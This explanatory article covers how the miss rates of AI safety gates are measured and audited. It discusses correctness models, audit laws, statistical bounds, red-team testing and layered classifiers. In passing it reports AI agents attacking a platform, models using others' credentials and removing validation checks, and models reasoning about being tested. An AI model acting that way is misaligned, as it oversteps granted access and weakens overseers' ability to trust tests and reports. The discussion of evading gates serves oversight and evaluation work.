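Some operators have promised certain customers not to read their prompts and responses. Under OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company doesn't keep eligible business customers' prompts and responses after processing them. Its staff can't read this content even if an automated check flags it, except for images that may show child sexual abuse. OpenAI is also introducing a system that checks for patterns across related exchanges and reports only the category and severity of a problem to OpenAI. The customer receives the full alert and decides whether to share the content.

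Anthropic at first took a different approach. From June 2026, its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required business customers to let the company keep exchanges with its most capable models for 30 days. Employees could not read these exchanges by default, but approved reviewers could get access through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. Retention would have preserved evidence of missed violations, but a review process that starts from flags would not have counted them.

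Anthropic dropped the requirement less than three months after introducing it, as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports. The planned replacement, described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage. Automated systems send their flags to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Banks and hospitals have good reason to want this because strict rules often govern who may read their records.

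Customers could label samples of their own traffic, but each has only a small part of the total. A bank with 10,000 exchanges a day and the same frequency of misses as in the example would average one miss every ten days. To have a 95% chance of finding even one, it would need to label all its unflagged traffic for a month.

OpenAI's no-retention terms exclude its consumer ChatGPT plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI can study consumer conversations more freely, but a miss rate measured on them may not hold for a bank's software.

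Reviewers who read single exchanges can also miss violations that span several conversations. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, told reporters about a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Each question may be acceptable on its own, so a reviewer who labels randomly chosen exchanges would probably count no violation, even if the two together were preparation for an attack.

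### Test sets and live traffic

Operators that can't label live traffic often instead use test sets that are already labeled. But developers choose test items for their difficulty, not for how often they occur. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* includes "Production Benchmarks" built around cases where existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses. OpenAI warns that error rates on these benchmarks don't represent average production traffic.

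Faulkner and colleagues tried to make test sets more useful for private traffic that no one is allowed to read. They trained or prompted a second model, which they call a correctness model, to predict whether a gate's verdict on a text is right. The correctness model learns from public, labelled data, and an operator could then run it on the private traffic.

The researchers used 13 datasets containing about 46,500 texts in total. These include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract information, harmless questions and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model processes. Companies often don't disclose the scores or inner workings of their commercial gates, so the researchers used three open guard models as stand-ins and gave the correctness models only the text and the verdict.

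To imitate the move from testing to live use, the researchers trained the correctness model on 12 of the 13 datasets and used it to judge the guard's verdicts on the remaining one. They repeated this with each dataset held out in turn and averaged the results, counting each dataset equally. The table's last two columns are for each guard's most accurate correctness model.

| Guard model | Miss rate | Over-blocking rate | Guard's verdicts correct | Correctness model's predictions correct | Datasets with a gain |
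|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2 billion parameters) | 59% | 10% | 58% | 84% | 11 of 13 |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | 46% | 7% | 68% | 79% | 6 of 13 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion) | 49% | 6% | 69% | 83% | 9 of 13 |

The baseline is a model that always predicts that the guard is right, so it is correct as often as the guard. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a large general model, was given ten labelled examples in its prompt and beat this baseline by about 26 percentage points for Granite Guardian, 11 for Qwen3Guard and 14 for gpt-oss-safeguard. Smaller models that the researchers trained for the task gained at most 15 points, and some did worse than the baseline.

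Each guard in this study has only two possible verdicts, so predicting that a verdict is wrong amounts to giving the text the opposite label. GPT-5.4 was in effect acting as a second guard, and much of its advantage may come simply from being a larger and newer model. It caught 72% of Granite Guardian's wrong verdicts but only about 61% of those from the other two guards. An operator that used GPT-5.4 to count missed violations would still have to find out how many GPT-5.4 had missed.

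#### Failures on unfamiliar data

The correctness models did much better on some held-out datasets than on others. For Qwen3Guard, even the best one improved on fewer than half of them. For Granite Guardian, the two most accurate versions gained nothing on a set of email prompt injections or on OpenOrca, the set of ordinary harmless questions. The OpenOrca result matters because most live traffic is harmless too.

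The predicted probabilities were also poorly calibrated. The lowest average calibration error was 20.6%, excluding GPT-5.4, which gave only verdicts. If an operator estimated the number of errors in its traffic by adding up the predicted chances that each verdict is wrong, the total could therefore be very inaccurate, especially when the true frequency of misses is 1 in 100,000.

The predictions were better at ranking verdicts by reliability. Across the three guards, 33% to 44% of verdicts were wrong. By keeping only those that the best correctness model rated most likely to be correct, Faulkner and colleagues could retain 24% to 36% of all verdicts, with no more than 10% of the retained ones wrong. An operator could accept these and send the rest to a stronger automated check. The researchers recommend this use and advise against treating the probabilities as estimates of accuracy in live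 use.

They also tested a stricter form of privacy, in which even the correctness model couldn't read the text. Instead, it received a string of 3,072 ones and zeros representing the text's general meaning, with random noise added. Accuracy rose by 3 points for gpt-oss-safeguard and 1 point for Granite Guardian, but fell slightly for Qwen3Guard. For Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard, the correctness model could pick out fewer than 2% of verdicts as reliable at the 10% error level.

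#### Why 46% to 59% is not a live miss rate

A gate's miss rate on live traffic depends on which violations people actually send:

live miss rate = Σ (share of violations of type k) × (miss rate for type k).

Averaging miss rates over datasets gives each dataset equal weight, regardless of how common its kind of violation is in actual use. A collection of 520 harmful requests counts as much as a sample of 6,000 jailbreaks, and neither number reflects how often users send them. Suppose a guard misses 10% of plain harmful requests and 90% of prompt injections. Its equal-weight average is 50%. If 95% of the violations on a service are plain requests and the rest are prompt injections, its miss rate there is 14%. If the proportions are reversed, it is 86%.

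Several of the datasets consist of prompt injections, and a hidden instruction such as "forward this email" may not be harmful in itself. A guard trained to recognise violent or sexual content could let it through and still work as designed. Those misses would matter little to an operator that uses the guard only to detect violent or sexual content.

The live rate could be higher or lower than these averages. Many of the test texts are attacks people designed to get past safeguards, so they are probably harder to catch than most real violations. But a service may receive kinds of violation that none of the 13 datasets contains. Faulkner and colleagues had no labelled production traffic to estimate the shares in the formula from.

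## Who audits the gates, and under what duty

By December 2026, several governments had passed laws on outside checks of AI developers' safeguards, but the main audit duties start only in 2027 and 2028. None of these laws clearly requires a developer to report the miss rate of its output gate.

| Regime | Who checks | What the checker can see | Must anyone report an error rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
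| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The EU's AI Office if it chooses, and outside evaluators under the code | Documents, test results and the model | No |
| EU Digital Services Act | An outside auditor every year, for ChatGPT from 2027 | All relevant data, and the premises | Yes for moderation of users' content, doubtful for a chatbot's own text |
| Illinois SB 315 | An outside auditor every year from 2028 | All materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | No |
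| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody has to | Whatever the client agrees to share | No |
| White House accord | An outside auditor, voluntarily | Whatever the company agrees to share | No |

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets duties for companies that make general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Article 55 applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The company must test such a model, including with deliberate attacks, but doesn't have to hire an auditor. It must also reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

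The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, which could include a gate's policy, thresholds and test data. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether the company complies, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access through the API or even to source code. This power to evaluate covers the model, but it's less clear whether it also covers a separate classifier that the company runs alongside it.

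A code of practice from July 2025 gives companies a way to show that they meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta declined. The code's safety and security chapter lists filters on inputs and outputs among the possible safeguards, and requires safeguards that hold up under attack. Signatories report their test results to the AI Office and must normally also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anybody qualified.

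After release, signatories also give outside evaluators access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators can use it to learn what the model can do, but not how well a gate works. To measure that, they need to send the same requests with the gate on and off and count how many harmful answers the gate stops. The code sets no maximum for the share of harmful answers that gets through, and it gives evaluators no general right to sample live conversations.

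### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is the first chatbot on the list, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, and OpenAI reported about 159.1 million monthly users of its search function in the EU. OpenAI must comply by January 2027 and then have an outside audit every year. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of its global annual revenue for breaches.

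It's uncertain how much of ChatGPT an auditor will examine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the designation rests on web search, which many conversations never use. They think the ordinary chat function could still count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess. If the Commission disagrees, the audit might not cover the gate on most of ChatGPT's traffic.

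Article 37 of the DSA lets the auditor demand all relevant data, enter the premises and question staff. These powers should be enough to obtain policies, thresholds, logs and samples of live decisions, if they bear on one of the company's duties. For each duty, the auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one, and must explain any part they could not audit.

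The DSA also comes closest to requiring an error rate. Under Article 15, a service that moderates content by automated means must publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". But the DSA defines content moderation as action against material "provided by recipients of the service", meaning its users. That covers a user's prompt but arguably not a response that OpenAI's own model generates, so the duty may not extend to the output gate.

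Even where the duty applies, the company has a lot of freedom to choose what to report. Wei and colleagues, who designed their sampling method for this article, argue that "accuracy" should mean both precision and recall, not overall accuracy.

This freedom limits what auditors of platform moderation can conclude. Suppose a platform reports that 4% of its automated removals were reversed on appeal. The auditor can confirm the figure from the appeal records, but it covers only removals that somebody appealed. The platform could therefore get a positive opinion on its reporting whether it missed 5% of violations or 50%.

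Researchers may eventually learn more about the gates than the auditors do. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the DSA lets vetted researchers request data to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards are adequate. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to study whether Google's AI-written summaries take readers away from news sites. A vetted researcher could, in principle, request a sample of gate decisions. People without vetted status have a right only to publicly accessible data, which excludes private chats.

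### Annual audits in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on 6 July 2026, after the state's House voted 110 to 0 in favor (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law on the safety of large AI developers, after California's and New York's, and the first to require a yearly independent audit. The earlier laws generally require developers to assess and disclose their risks (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026), so the public depends on the developers' own accounts.

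The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. From 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and pay an outsider to check that it does. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon. The audit would therefore cover a gate against weapon recipes if the framework relies on one, but normally not a gate against harassment or sexual images.

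The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary". This could include everything an error-rate audit needs, but the act doesn't specifically mention logs, thresholds or live samples. A developer could argue that an auditor doesn't need to read conversations to check compliance with a framework that never mentions them. The developer can also require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can limit note-taking.

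The auditor has to report whether the company substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls and describe how the audit was done. The auditor does not have to report an error rate. The company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. If the company skips the audit or violates its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

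### California's rules for auditors

California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to set up a procedure by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that no developer has to hire one. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, also calls the framework voluntary.

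Developers may still have a reason to volunteer. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court can consider that the developer was audited to a recognised standard, although this doesn't decide the case. An applicant for designation must describe the benchmarks and metrics it proposes to use. The agency must also convene working groups to identify standards, and these must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The groups could agree on how to measure a gate's errors, but the law doesn't require them to.

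AB 1405, signed alongside SB 813, creates a public register of AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reports that from 2029, only registered auditors may sell the audits the law covers, and people can complain to the state about those audits. Auditors may not negotiate a job with a client during the audit or have a financial or other interest in the client that would be expected to impair their independence. An earlier draft of the bill would have barred them from joining a client for 12 months after an audit.

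Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that these laws were a first step and that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". The Illinois duty, however, begins in 2028.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on AI safety. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and courts can't enforce it, so a company wouldn't break the law by withholding its logs from the auditor.

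In an executive order earlier in 2026, the US government asked for a month of access to advanced models before their release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Officials could test a gate in that month if the developer supplied it with the model, but they would have no live traffic to sample.

### Compliance and error rates

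A developer can pass an audit of compliance with its own framework and still do badly in an audit of how often its gate errs. Suppose a framework commits a company to test its weapons classifier before every release and to have a senior manager approve the result. A compliance auditor reads the test reports, checks the dates and interviews the manager. The company passes if these are in order, even when the test found that the classifier misses 40% of violations and the manager approved it anyway.

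An error-rate auditor would draw a sample, have people label it and report the 40% error rate, but might not check whether anybody signed the form. A company could fail the compliance audit over missing paperwork even if its gate misses only 2%.

Compliance audits catch some failures that error-rate audits miss. For example, Anthropic's bioweapon filters lapsed for eleven months. An auditor could have found the lapse in an afternoon by comparing the live settings with the company's written commitments. Measuring the classifier's misses on a test system would not have revealed it, because the classifier was switched on there.

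The two kinds of audit coincide if the framework sets a numerical target. If a developer promised in its Illinois framework to keep the miss rate below 5% on a named test, the auditor would have to check whether it did, and the developer could be fined for breaking the promise. But the developer writes the framework, and a promise to use "appropriate classifiers" is much harder to break, so the law gives companies a reason to stay vague.

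### What developers offer without a legal duty

Developers do a lot of testing, but mostly by themselves. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes in-house programmes at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that combine automated tests with attacks by specialists. In October 2026, OpenAI described testing its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to disable them. Some testers come from outside, such as those Anthropic paid to attack its classifiers. Outside testers usually send requests and check the responses, without getting a sample of other people's conversations.

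Companies also publish risk reports that describe the dangers they found in a model and the safeguards they rely on. These reports have been a central part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* since February 2026. A report can include a miss rate, but the company chooses the test and the wording.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period, could learn more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Because they would be there every day, these evaluators could watch thresholds change and sample live traffic. The terms the company gives them determine whether they can publish a bad result.

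A voluntary arrangement can depend heavily on the company under scrutiny. In the summer of 2026, the non-profit evaluator METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. The work used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. METR also relied on a model from the same family as those that had taken part in the attack. Its findings may still be right, but the investigation needed OpenAI's goodwill, and the model doing the analysis may have shared blind spots with the models it analysed.

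### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil have long used them, and OpenAI described safety cases for its own work in September 2026. Unlike a compliance audit, which starts from a list of duties, a safety case starts from a claim about harm. The developer breaks that claim down into smaller claims until each rests on evidence a reviewer can check.

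For an output gate, the top claim might be that no more than a stated number of violations a day reach users. If V is the number of violating exchanges, u the share of them that never pass through the gate, and m the gate's miss rate, then

violations that reach users = V × [u + (1 − u) × m].

In the running example, V is 1,000 a day. Suppose 2% of the violations take a route without a gate, perhaps through an old version of the app, and the gate misses 10% of the rest. About 118 then reach users. If the developer improves the classifier until it misses only 1%, the number falls to about 30, of which 20 bypass the gate. A safety case that presented only the classifier's test results would leave out two-thirds of the violations that still reach users.

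The developer would therefore need evidence for u and m, and for V if the top claim is a number per day. It would also have to argue that the written policy covers the outputs that do harm, that a flag leads to a block, and that the version it tested is the one in operation. Finally, it would need a plan for changes in the model or the traffic, since the evidence may then no longer apply.

The format makes gaps easier to find, but the developer still writes the argument and selects the evidence. A reviewer should ask for cases that count against the argument, such as known misses and failed tests. Without access to the logs, the reviewer cannot tell whether the developer handed over all such cases.

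### The dispute over mandatory access

The case for mandatory access is that operators hold the evidence about misses and have little reason to share bad news that nobody else could discover. A company can also withdraw a voluntary offer of access at any time. Citizen Portal reports that at a committee hearing on AB 1405, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition compared AI audits with audited financial statements, without which he said businesses would not work. The comparison is fair about the need for trust, but AI auditors lack an agreed definition of a miss like the one accountants have for revenue.

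Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce made this objection at the same hearing, calling an earlier draft of the bill "premature" because there are no objective standards for auditing AI or for judging the auditors. Anthropic's research supports her first point. Kumari reports that in November 2026 the company criticised tests that count refusals to single prompts, because a model may refuse at first and comply only after several follow-up questions. Anthropic prefers to simulate whole conversations and fail any that contains an inappropriate response.

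The choice of unit can change the result enormously. If a gate and its model let through a violation in 2% of responses to a persistent user, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in ten responses is

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%.

Two auditors could honestly report error rates of 2% and 18% for the same system if they defined the rate differently. A law that required "the error rate" without defining it would let each company pick the lower number. That is a good reason to define the term first, but audits need not wait for a perfect definition, since an auditor can publish both figures and explain the difference.

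Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. In the running example, the 9.6 million labels needed for a useful estimate of misses would take 80,000 hours. At an assumed $50 an hour, they would cost $4 million, or 0.8% of the revenue at which the Illinois duty begins. Better sampling would lower the cost. A small company with the same base rate would need almost as many labels and could not afford them. Requests for weapon recipes are probably far rarer than 1 in 10,000, so even a rich company may not find enough real violations for a useful estimate of the risks most central to the Illinois duty. Its auditor would then have to rely mainly on test attacks.

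Developers also worry about revealing secrets. On-site reading and redaction, as in Illinois, address much of the risk that an audit could help people evade a gate. But a right to see all necessary materials helps an auditor little if the operator has promised customers not to keep their conversations. The auditor would then need the customer's cooperation, or a sample taken before deletion under rules the customer had accepted.

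Sceptics of audits complain instead that the audited company pays the auditor. Illinois and California both allow this but forbid fees that depend on the result, and Illinois also bars either side from having a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but they don't stop a company from choosing a lenient auditor or replacing a strict one the following year. The DSA goes further by excluding auditors who have worked for the company for more than ten years in a row or have recently sold it other services. A regulator could further reduce the pressure on auditors by assigning them and collecting their fees itself, although it would first need enough qualified people.

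## What test results prove about the miss rate

To put a miss rate into a safety case, a developer has to test the gate, but any test covers only a small part of the cases the gate will handle in use. With a probabilistic guarantee, the developer extends the result to untested cases by claiming that, under named assumptions, the miss rate is at most α with confidence at least 1 − δ. If α is 1% and δ is 5%, the developer claims that the gate misses at most 1% of violations, and has used a method that produces a false claim of this kind in at most 5% of tests.

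The statement also has to include the rate's denominator. Kuamr and colleagues describe "residual risk" as the probability that a model generates harmful content and the gate then accepts it, but their formula gives the probability that the gate accepts content given that it is harmful. If 1% of a model's responses are harmful and the gate misses 10% of those, the description gives 0.1% and the formula gives 10%, which is the miss rate.

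A benchmark score describes a fixed list of items, so it doesn't guarantee a miss rate on anything else. A gate that lets through 40 of 1,000 test violations has a miss rate of exactly 4% on that list, but its miss rate elsewhere is unknown. Calibration doesn't limit misses either. Even if exactly 80% of the messages scored 0.8 are violations, a gate with a threshold of 0.9 lets all of those violations through. A gate may also have no known failures only because nobody looked for them.

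### From a count of misses to a bound

Suppose an auditor has n violations, chosen at random from all those on a service, and the gate misses x of them. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the miss rate p at which x or fewer misses would have a probability of exactly δ:

Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = δ, summed over i from 0 to x.

Each term is the probability of exactly i misses, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. At any miss rate above the bound, a result this good would have a probability below δ. Statisticians call the bound "exact" because it uses these probabilities directly instead of approximating them with a bell curve, which is inaccurate when misses are few.

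If the gate misses nothing, only the term for i = 0 remains. At 95% confidence,

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a filter catches all n violations in a test, the auditor can be 95% confident that its miss rate is at most about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. For example, no misses in 3,000 violations shows a miss rate of at most about 0.1%. To show a rate of at most one in a million, the auditor needs about 3 million violations without a miss. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

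A few misses don't ruin the test, but they raise the bound:

| Misses among 3,000 violations | Observed miss rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.56% |
| 30 | 1.00% | 1.35% |

The service in the running example has 1,000 violations a day, so an auditor would need every violation from more than eight years to collect 3 million. Even 3,000 are hard to collect, because at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 the auditor would have to label about 30 million random exchanges to find them. So nearly everyone tests gates on violations from some other source, and the bound then applies only to that source.

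### What the bound assumes

The bound holds if the auditor chose the violations at random from those the gate will receive, labelled them correctly and tested the same gate the operator runs. Each of these conditions often fails.

Test sets built from difficult items fail the first condition. Kumar and colleagues' attack set, for instance, includes jailbreaks that had already got past the safeguards of leading models. OpenAI says, in an account of safeguards for long-running models, that an evaluation is most useful if it reflects the mix and length of tasks in real use. It built its own tests from failures it had observed, and found that better results on them led to safer behaviour in use. Those tests were evidently useful to engineers, but they over-represent past failures compared with real use.

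The items must also be independent. Suppose a developer writes 100 harmful requests and has a language model produce 30 paraphrases of each, for a set of 3,000 items. If the gate treats all paraphrases of a request alike, the set has only 100 independent items, and a test with no misses shows a miss rate of at most 3%, not 0.1%.

Labelling errors can hide misses completely. Suppose a classifier selects the violations for the test but recognises only 90% of all violations. If the gate misses the same 10%, it catches every violation in the test set. The auditor would report a miss rate of at most 0.1% when the true rate is 10%.

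*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares one of Anthropic's checks with a stronger classifier. After each response, a short instruction asks Claude to report whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind, and how urgently a person should review it. On Claude Fable 5, this check flagged 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The paper also reports that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not found, so the stronger classifier's labels can't be complete.

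Suppose there were 1,000 harmful conversations and the stronger classifier flagged 800 of them. Self-assessment would catch 624 of those 800, plus anywhere from none to all of the other 200. Its true catch rate could be anywhere from 62% to 82%, even if every flag by the stronger classifier was correct.

The gate must not change between the test and its use, and neither should the model behind it. Some models can recognise a test, which further complicates testing the model and gate together. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with high rates of "metagaming", which involves reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in use, so such tests can help developers rank models even when the error rates don't carry over.

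Passing a test is weaker evidence of a low miss rate if the developer kept testing gates until one passed. A gate with a true miss rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of catching every violation in a sample of 3,000. If a developer tests ten such gates, each on its own sample, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will catch every violation. Certified selection methods adjust the bound on the miss rate for the number of gates tried.

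### China's pass mark

China's security standard for generative AI sets a sample size and a pass mark, so one can calculate what a pass proves. The standards committee TC260 published the requirements in February 2024 as a technical document, TC260-003. The scheme then became part of a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, which came into force on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but providers use this kind of assessment when they register a public chatbot with the authorities.

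Under this scheme, a provider keeps a library of at least 10,000 banned keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The questions cover 31 kinds of risk, including incitement to subversion, discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets. Assessors put at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions to the model and have people judge the answers. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Assessors then make two more checks with the same sample size and pass mark, one using the keyword library and the other using a classifier.

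Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers pass. The observed failure rate is 10%, and the Clopper–Pearson upper bound at 95% confidence is 11.7%. A service with a true failure rate of 11% would get at least 900 passing answers about one time in six. With four attempts on new samples, it would have about a 50% chance of doing so at least once.

The 12% bound covers answers to questions from the provider's own bank, asked one at a time as the assessors asked them. If the bank contains only 2,000 questions, the sample includes half of them, and the bound for the whole bank falls to about 11%. Neither figure applies to live traffic, because the questions are not a random sample of what users ask.

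A passing test result for the whole service doesn't limit how high the output gate's miss rate could be, because an answer can also pass when the model declines or the question produces nothing harmful. Suppose the model would have given 200 unacceptable answers without the gate, and the gate stopped 100 of them. If the test allows 100 unacceptable answers, the service passes even though its gate missed half the violations.

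A service can also pass the overall test while failing every question on one risk. The minimum for some risks is only 20 questions, which is 1% of a bank of 2,000, so a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten of them. A service could fail all ten and still pass with 90 other failures. Even if it passed all ten, its failure rate on that risk could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

If a provider already filters its answers with the same keyword library that the assessors use, no remaining answer can contain a listed word. The keyword check will then find no failures, however many harmful answers avoid those words. Human reviewers can find such answers, so their check provides better evidence.

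The standard also tests refusals. Assessors choose at least 300 questions from a separate bank of questions that the model should decline, and it must decline at least 95% of them. If it declines exactly 95% of 300, the upper bound on the share it would wrongly answer is just under 8%. In a second test, the model may decline no more than 5% of at least 300 questions that it should answer. This test matters because a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first.

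### Hours of attack without a full success

Developers often cite the time that expert testers, or red teams, spent attacking a gate. Anthropic's paid testers, for example, made about 198,000 attempts on Constitutional Classifiers++ over an estimated 1,736 hours without a full success on all eight target questions. This result does not justify using the rule of three to conclude that the miss rate is at most 3 in 198,000, or 0.0015%.

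The testers weren't a random sample of users, and their attempts weren't independent, because people who attack a gate learn from each failure and change their approach. A tester who found a working method could repeat it thousands of times and produce almost any success rate, since the number of attempts depends partly on when people stop.

The testing hours can also be used to estimate how often testers fully succeed. If they found full successes at a constant average rate per hour, finding none in 1,736 hours would show, at 95% confidence, a rate of at most one per 580 hours. For one person, 580 hours is about 14 weeks of full-time work. At that maximum rate, 1,000 users who each spent two hours would together find three or four successes on average, if they were as skilled as the testers and no better informed. Any one of them could publish the method for everyone else to use.

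Results from one group of testers may not apply to another. Outside experts fully defeated the previous version of Anthropic's gate after the paid testers had failed. When testers fail to defeat a gate, that still suggests an attack takes considerable effort, particularly if they were well paid and had good tools. But it doesn't measure how many ordinary violations get through.

Tests with automated attackers can measure a miss rate, but the rate depends on the attacker. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes tests in which an adaptive system tried to recover a model's hidden reasoning. On average, 54.0% of its attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones. The model changed along with the safeguards, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from the safeguards.

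An average success rate of 0.2% also doesn't show how the successes are distributed, which determines whether repeated attempts help an attacker. If every attempt has an independent 0.2% chance, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If attempts always succeed on one target in 500 and never on the others, repeating them on the same target doesn't improve the attacker's chances.

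Attack tests are better at finding failures than at counting them. OpenAI gives "auditor agents" a lot of computing power to look for misbehaviour that may be too rare to appear in routine traffic. The agents change tasks and settings, and adapt each attempt to the model's last response. In these tests, models have used other people's credentials and removed validation checks that blocked their progress. When a finding exposes a gap, OpenAI builds a fixed test from it. One confirmed failure proves that failure is possible, and no number of clean results can rule that possibility out.

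### Single prompts and whole conversations

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, gives advice on designing, running and reporting safety tests. In it, the company acknowledges that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". Much of the advice concerns how such a score can mislead.

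Single-prompt tests can miss failures that appear later in a conversation. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's warning that a model which handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Kumari describes Anthropic's example of a romance scam that the user gradually presents as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation shows an intention to target vulnerable people.

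If a system handles 3,000 random opening messages without a failure, the 0.1% bound on its failure rate applies only to opening messages. The fifth message in a conversation comes from a different population, because it depends on the four before it and on the model's replies. Cisco, which sells security products, warns that a system that does well on single prompts can fail much more often when an attacker keeps trying.

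In the simulated conversations that Anthropic prefers, one AI model plays the user and responds to the tested model's answers. A fixed script can't adapt to an unexpected reply, so its next line may make no sense.

One inappropriate reply fails a conversation, so failures are counted by conversation. A test with 300 conversations of ten replies each has 3,000 replies, but replies in the same conversation aren't independent. If all 300 conversations pass, the bound is 1% of conversations, and it applies to the users the model simulates. Running 30 scenarios 100 times each would show how much results vary by chance in those scenarios, but almost nothing about scenarios the developer didn't think of.

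Failing a conversation for a single bad reply also makes the grader's errors matter more. If an AI judge wrongly fails 1% of good replies and its errors are independent, it will fail about 10% of ten-reply conversations in which every reply was good. According to Kumari, Anthropic notes that a judge may also rate a response as safe because it includes a warning, even if harmful information follows. Judges may also favour longer answers and models from their own company. Anthropic therefore advises developers to compare the judge's verdicts with those of human experts.

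A test that counts refusals can give wrong labels even when the grader makes no mistakes. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well, even where refusing is the wrong response. Anthropic wants developers to test for both harmful compliance and unnecessary refusals, report statistical uncertainty, and document their settings. Without the uncertainty and settings, outsiders can't calculate a bound on the miss rate or repeat the test.

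### When several gates work together

Companies often reply that no single gate has to be nearly perfect, because several layers make up for one another. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* puts it as stacking interventions "to create safety through redundancy". This can work very well. If three gates each miss 10% of violations and their misses are independent, all three miss the same violation with a probability of

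0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

But if all three fail on the same items, the combined miss rate is still 10%. In general,

P(all miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses | A misses) × P(C misses | A and B miss).

The second and third factors are miss rates on the violations that earlier gates let through. Those violations are likely to be harder to detect than average, so a gate that misses 10% of all violations may miss a much larger share of these.

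Even a small group of shared failures can outweigh the rest. Suppose 1% of violations look harmless to all three gates, perhaps because they are in a language that none of the gates handles well. Each gate also misses about 9% of the others independently, which brings its total to 10%. The combined miss rate is then

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 1.1%.

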